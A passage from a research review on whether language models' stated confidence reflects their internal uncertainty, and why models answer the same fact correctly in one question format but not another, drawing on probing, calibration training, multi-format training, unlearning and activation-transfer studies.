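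The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain the information, but the model doesn't use it when it states its confidence. When the model had to rate and solve a problem in the same reply, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

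A small cosine doesn't prove that the two signals are independent. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals if the activations vary along both together. Written confidence had AUROCs of around 0.7 in the tests by Yuan and by Kim, so it does carry some information about accuracy.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they added a "confidence" vector to the activations, strong enough to move the stated confidence towards the probe's estimate. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 15 to 4 points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. This shows that researchers can control stated confidence through the activations. But the probe was trained on labelled answers, and a program could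 have printed the probe's estimate directly.

### No access, or a habit of sounding sure?

A model's written confidence could be unreliable because the part of the model that writes the number has no access to the model's uncertainty, or because training led the model to write high numbers regardless of how uncertain it is.

There is good evidence that models state high confidence out of habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which the reward models used in training scored confident answers higher, whether right or wrong. But post-training can't be the only cause, since the base models in their study already had an average error of .39 with written percentages.

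The low AUROC of written confidence could reflect a reporting habit rather than lack of access. Adding 30 points to every number would leave the AUROC unchanged, but writing "95%" for nearly everything creates ties, which lower it. Other evidence suggests that the model does have something to report. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models form a representation of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and it contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

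Training a model to state its confidence offers another test. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence *q*. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals its true chance *p* of being right, where the reward is *p*². The model therefore gains both from being right more often and from stating its true chance. When only correctness is rewarded, *q* doesn't affect the reward, and the paper found that such training often made calibration worse.

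Such a reward can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore argues that a strong habit of reporting high confidence limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and adds a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. The method raised the AUROC on familiar kinds of question from .84 to .88. This confidence was read from the probabilities of the digits, so CalibSFT improved more than the choice of written number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that written numbers still collapsed to a handful of values after calibration training. Its method instead reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which lets training adjust the score directly.

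*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model that had been confident in its wrong answers became uncertain about them after calibration training. The paper concludes that the model already had a signal of its uncertainty and that training made it better at putting that signal into words. But the training also used information about which of the model's answers were right, so the model could have learned a new way to predict its errors, just as a probe does.

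Transfer to new kinds of question is better evidence, because correcting a general habit should help on all of them. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of .86 on new trivia questions and .93 on arithmetic, but only .61 on predicting the last word of a passage and .62 on school maths problems. Calibration was often poor on the new tasks. The last-word score rose to .85 after training on several tasks that included it. Correcting a habit can't explain such uneven transfer. It seems the models already had a usable estimate of their ability on some tasks but needed labelled examples to build one on others.

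Even a good confidence estimate may reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what the particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so at least a small part of what it had learned was specific to itself.

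## Why the same fact passes in one format and fails in another

A model that answers a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another may have stored the fact once but have trouble using it in some formats. Or it may have learned a separate skill for each format, so that learning to complete "Maria Silva's favourite sport is" does little to help it judge whether Maria Silva plays hockey. An auditor can recover the fact with a better question in the first case, but may find nothing to recover in the second.

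### A hundred invented people

Karvonen and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between formats with PersonaQA, a test about invented people. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues introduced the test, but their data is not public, so Karvonen's team made its own version with a hundred people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The team shuffled these facts so that names gave no clue to them. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. A language model wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma-2-9B on the 50,000 texts.

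The models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" On yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", they scored about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since the correct answers were split evenly between yes and no. Karvonen and colleagues call this knowledge brittle and suggest that the models' activations may not represent it robustly.

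A model that knows 80% of the facts and guesses the rest should get 90% on yes/no questions. A score of 55% could also come from a shift in the model's criterion, the amount of evidence it needs to answer yes, even when half the correct answers are yes. The table shows three ways to score 55%, assuming the evidence varies equally for true and false statements.

| Yes to true statements | Yes to false statements | Accuracy | d′ | Accuracy with an unbiased threshold |
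|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.3 | 55% |
| 12% | 2% | 55% | 0.9 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 55% | 2.4 | 89% |

The model in the first row has learned almost none of the facts, while the model in the last row has learned nearly all of them but rarely answers yes. We can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone, but we could by the AUROC of the yes and no logits.

Models sometimes score close to chance on true/false questions because their threshold for answering "True" is too low or too high. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the same reasoning problems in several formats. On maths problems, Gemma 7B was right 98% of the time when the correct answer was "True" and 10% when it was "False", an average of 54%. GPT-3.5 had almost the same average on story puzzles but favoured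 "False", scoring 16% when the correct answer was "True" and 93% when it was "False".

The threshold explains only part of these failures. Gemma solved 59% of the maths problems when it wrote the answer itself, so by guessing on the rest it should have scored about 79% on true/false questions. Its hit and false-alarm rates imply that it would score only about 66% even with an unbiased threshold. In at least 36% of the cases where the answer was "False", Gemma's reasoning was correct but its verdict was wrong. The researchers noticed that models sometimes chose a verdict before doing the working.

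Karvonen and colleagues' oracles provide some evidence that the PersonaQA facts are present in the activations. The oracles read activations from the sentence "My name is", followed by a person's name. Their accuracy on open questions was only about 14% for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. But on yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the fine-tuned models that had learned the facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may reach information that the fine-tuned models often fail to use when answering yes/no questions.

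This doesn't fit well with the idea that the activations barely represent the facts, though 55% is easy to beat. We also can't use the result to tell a threshold problem from a missing skill, because the oracles had trained on 336,000 yes/no examples, split roughly evenly between the two answers. That training could have taught them both a balanced threshold and how to check a claim. With Claude, changing the learning rate sometimes moved the oracle's yes/no and open scores in opposite directions. We would expect this if the two formats relied on separate skills, but a moving threshold could also cause it.

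### A positive control for every wording

A positive control is a test on a case where the answer is known to be present. Jo ran one for the car-wash question by giving the oracle activations from the words in which the model stated its answer. Jo had set a pass mark of about 10 out of 16 cases. When asked the open-ended question "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right in 3 cases with a single activation, 3 with a majority vote over five, and 2 with a whole segment.

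The segment's activations stayed the same, but the score rose from 2 to 7 when the question asked what the model was recommending, and to 11 when it named the two possible answers. The difference between 2 and 11 is unlikely to be chance, but with 16 cases, the differences between 7 and the other two scores could be.

Jo concludes that a negative result from an oracle means nothing unless the same wording has passed a positive control. If Jo had used only the open question on activations from before the model stated its answer, the oracle would probably have found nothing, and the model would have seemed undecided. With the closed question, the oracle read "walk" just before the answer in 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%), compared with 17% on unrelated text.

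The control also has to work for each possible answer. In six other cases the model chose to drive, and the oracle correctly identified this in three. These three are weak evidence because the oracle usually answered "drive" anyway.

Jo suspects that the open question is too far from the oracle's training, which included many yes/no questions but no questions asking what a model was about to answer. Distance from the training format could also explain the PersonaQA results. The biographies taught the models to write a person's facts after the name, which is close to answering an open question, but didn't teach them to judge a proposed fact.

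### Producing an answer and checking one

Distance from the training format can't be the only cause, because models trained on plain statements can find it easier to check a fact than to produce it, even though producing it is closer to their training format. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training data had ten paraphrases of each fact and no questions. All the models learned to check the facts before they could produce them, and for a time some could check them well but produce almost none. More training usually closed the gap.

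Davidson and colleagues let their models reason before answering. A model can then recall the fact, write it down and compare it with the proposed answer, which turns a yes/no question into an open one. This may be why checking an answer was no harder than producing one, but it can't explain how models checked facts they couldn't yet produce.

The models may have relied on familiarity. A model could accept a statement because it associates the disease with the cure, without being able to name the cure when asked. Familiarity helps less in PersonaQA, where hockey may be the favourite sport of several people and the model has to identify which ones.

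A second experiment supports this account. Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on the same facts with new answers. The models then gave only the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers in yes/no questions. A yes may therefore show only that the model has seen a claim before, even if it has since learned something that contradicts it. Training on unrelated facts also harmed the models' ability to produce answers much more than their ability to check them.

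The team found a similar order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check facts about events with little coverage. With more coverage they could check the facts, and with the most they could also produce them, though they never fully reached this stage for lottery numbers. Using numbers may exaggerate the gap between checking and producing, because a rough idea of a share price can be enough to reject a wrong figure but not to produce the right one.

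Comparing scores instead of verdicts removes the threshold from the comparison. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, gave each candidate answer two scores:

producing = log [P(answer) / (1 − P(answer))]

checking = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it output "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Across many such pairs, scores from the completion and the yes/no question had a correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation arises because both methods can separate true pairs from false ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones, so the two methods share information but often differ on which answers are most plausible.

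Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank its checking scores in the same order as its producing scores. This raised the overall correlation between them to 0.94, but checking became slightly less accurate, with its AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.94. On a synonym task, the same training raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.77 but nearly destroyed the model's ability to produce the right words. Agreement between two formats is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a fact well.

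### Letters and continuations

A multiple-choice question adds another step, because the model must link its answer to a letter. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this step matters for 22 models. In the letter format, the model saw all the options, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters. In the continuation format, the model saw only the question or context, and they compared the probabilities of the words in each option, adjusted for length.

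| Benchmark | Letters | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (what a blank refers to) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

On HellaSwag, the models picked the right ending about 70% of the time when the endings were scored as continuations of the text, but did little better than the 25% expected from guessing when they had to give its letter. On the science questions, they did better when giving the letter. Many of those questions make sense only with the options in view, and surface form competition lowers the continuation scores. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

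Lee and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to training, since models first learn by predicting how a text continues. How closely a format resembles the training task therefore matters here too, but people were bad at judging this. When the team trained a classifier on human rules to choose a format for each question, average accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, was 17 points lower than with the better single format. A classifier trained on the models' own successes raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points on the three continuation benchmarks.

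That gain may not reflect hidden knowledge. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could exploit the model's position bias. Suppose a model always picks A in the letter format and guesses in the continuation format, on questions with two options. A classifier given the correct answer can choose the letter format whenever A is right and the continuation format otherwise, and the model will score 75% without knowing any of the answers. The smallest Qwen3 model's jump from 53% to 81% on WinoGrande looks suspiciously like this. The gaps in the table don't depend on the classifier.

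A model can also work out the right answer and then fail to choose the matching option. Song and colleagues gave Gemma 7B maths problems whose correct option was always "Something else". Its reasoning was right in 54% of cases, but it chose "Something else" in 2%. Models often recalculated until their result matched one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o chose correctly 98% of the time, so stronger models may not have this problem.

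### Training in several formats

If models lack practice with some formats, training on those formats should help. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right.

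The table shows GLM4-9B's results on questions left out of its training. For the third row, the team used all four formats for the 30% of training questions where the original model's accuracy varied most between formats. For the second row, they used the same number of training examples, all multiple choice. For the last row, they used about twice as many examples.

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | All four |
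|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Every question in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Extra multiple-choice training didn't much improve scores in any format except multiple choice. Mixed training improved scores in all four formats and raised the share of questions solved in every format by almost half. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with that share rising from 6.7% to 13.4% after full mixed training and to 6.8% after multiple-choice training alone.

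These results favour one store of knowledge shared across formats. The test questions were not in the training data, so practice with other questions can't have taught the model most of the facts it was tested on. More likely, it taught the model to use facts it already had. But a better threshold could explain part of the largest gain, which was on true/false questions. The improvement also transferred poorly to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, where no format gained more than about one point.

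The original model's scores also suggest that there is one store. The model solved 12% of the questions in all four formats, but it would have solved only about 2% if success in each format were independent of success in the others (0.477 × 0.626 × 0.248 × 0.266). The most it could have solved in all four was 25%, its score in the hardest format. This overlap doesn't prove that there is one store, since common facts would be easier to learn in every format even if a model learned them separately for each format.

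Liu and colleagues also report that GLM4-9B solved 77% of questions in at least one format, which makes the 12% look very low, but guessing inflates the 77%. A model that guessed every time would solve half of the true/false questions and about 16% of the four-option questions under the two-out-of-three rule, so it would solve about 58% of questions in at least one of those two formats.

### Facts that survive removal

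Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular information, for instance because the information is private or wrong. It is another way to test whether all formats use the same stored fact. If they do, erasing the fact should affect them all.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people. One method, which trained the model to refuse direct questions about them, cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and about 5% on multiple choice. Another method, which lowered the probability of texts about each person, cut the correct answer's probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice.

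Multiple choice has a higher floor, because with four options a model that has forgotten everything will still give the right letter about a quarter of the time. That can't explain a cut of only 5%. If the right letter started with a probability of 90%, complete forgetting would cut it by 72%, to 25%. Ye and colleagues point out that training can make a model less likely to write "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth without making it less likely to write the letter beside that year. On this account, the fact is still there and the training has only blocked some ways of expressing it. Someone who believes in separate skills would say the training removed one skill and left the others.

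The same paper proposes a method that redirects the model's internal representation of a person, so that the model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump, for example. Ye and colleagues report that this worked across formats better than the usual methods. This result shows that the formats share a representation of the person, but not that they share the fact about his birth, because the model would need to recognise the name first even if it used a separate skill for each format.

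Training a model to forget a claim using one set of questions can also affect its answers to other questions about that claim. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and trained models to forget the claims using only one set. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for OLMo-3-7B on computer science claims.

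| Training to forget | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| On the first set | 58.2 | 88.2 |
| On the second set | 78.4 | 83.6 |

Training on the first set hardly changed the score on the second, and Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns. But training on the second set lowered the score on the first by 16 points and on the second by only 6. A different method, applied to medical claims in a Llama model, greatly lowered both scores, but the model's MMLU score also fell from 65% to 47%, so the model lost much more than the targeted claims.

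A model may also score well after unlearning because some answers are easy to infer, which would hide some of what it has forgotten. For example, one claim in the test is that training a system on English job titles improves its results in English but harms them in other languages. A model could work that out without having read the paper, particularly when the question offers two possible endings.

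### Moving activations between formats

Neither explanation fits all of these results. The gains from mixed training suggest that formats share knowledge, but the uneven effects of unlearning suggest that models use partly separate processes to turn that knowledge into answers in different formats. Examining the model's internals is a more direct way to investigate.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations between words, such as opposites, in four Llama and Qwen models. They first found the attention heads with the largest effect on each model's answers and added up their outputs. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice prompts. They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They found such heads, but in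 every model the top five were all different from the five with the largest effect on answers.

Adding either kind of vector could change what a model wrote. The team gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The table shows which word or symbol gained the most probability when the team added a vector for opposites.

| Vector | Taken from open prompts | Taken from multiple-choice prompts |
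|---|---|---|
| From heads that drive answers | "sweet", +56 points | an opening bracket, +53 points |
| From heads that ignore format | "sweet", +49 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with a bracket, so that vector had encoded the format as well as the relation. The format-independent vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Models therefore have a representation of a relation that is shared across formats, but they seem to answer mostly through format-specific heads. The separation isn't complete, because when Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from open prompts into multiple-choice ones, the same answer-driving heads still had the largest effect.

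The prompt illustrated these relations with examples; they were not facts stored in training. To test stored facts, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same invented people but with different facts, so that Maria Silva plays hockey in copy A and cricket in copy B. Both copies would learn these facts only through open questions. They would also practise yes/no questions about other people, so that an unfamiliar format could not cause a failure. The researchers would then ask yes/no questions about Maria and calculate an AUROC from the logits, which does not depend on a threshold for answering yes. The score should be high if both formats draw on the same store of facts, and near 0.5 if they rely on separate skills.

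Next, they would record copy A's activations while it answers an open question about Maria's sport, and insert them into copy B while it judges whether she plays hockey. The name is the same in both copies, so it couldn't make B say yes by itself. If B shifts towards yes for hockey but not for other sports, B can use the information behind A's open answer to answer a yes/no question. If B doesn't shift, that favours separate skills, but only if the same transfer works between two open questions and between two yes/no questions. Otherwise, the transfer itself might have failed.

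The position of the transferred activations also matters. These language models process text from left to right, so if Maria's name comes before the question, the activations at her name are the same in every format, and any difference between formats must arise later. A transfer that works at the name but fails just before the answer would mean that the formats share the stored fact but use it differently.
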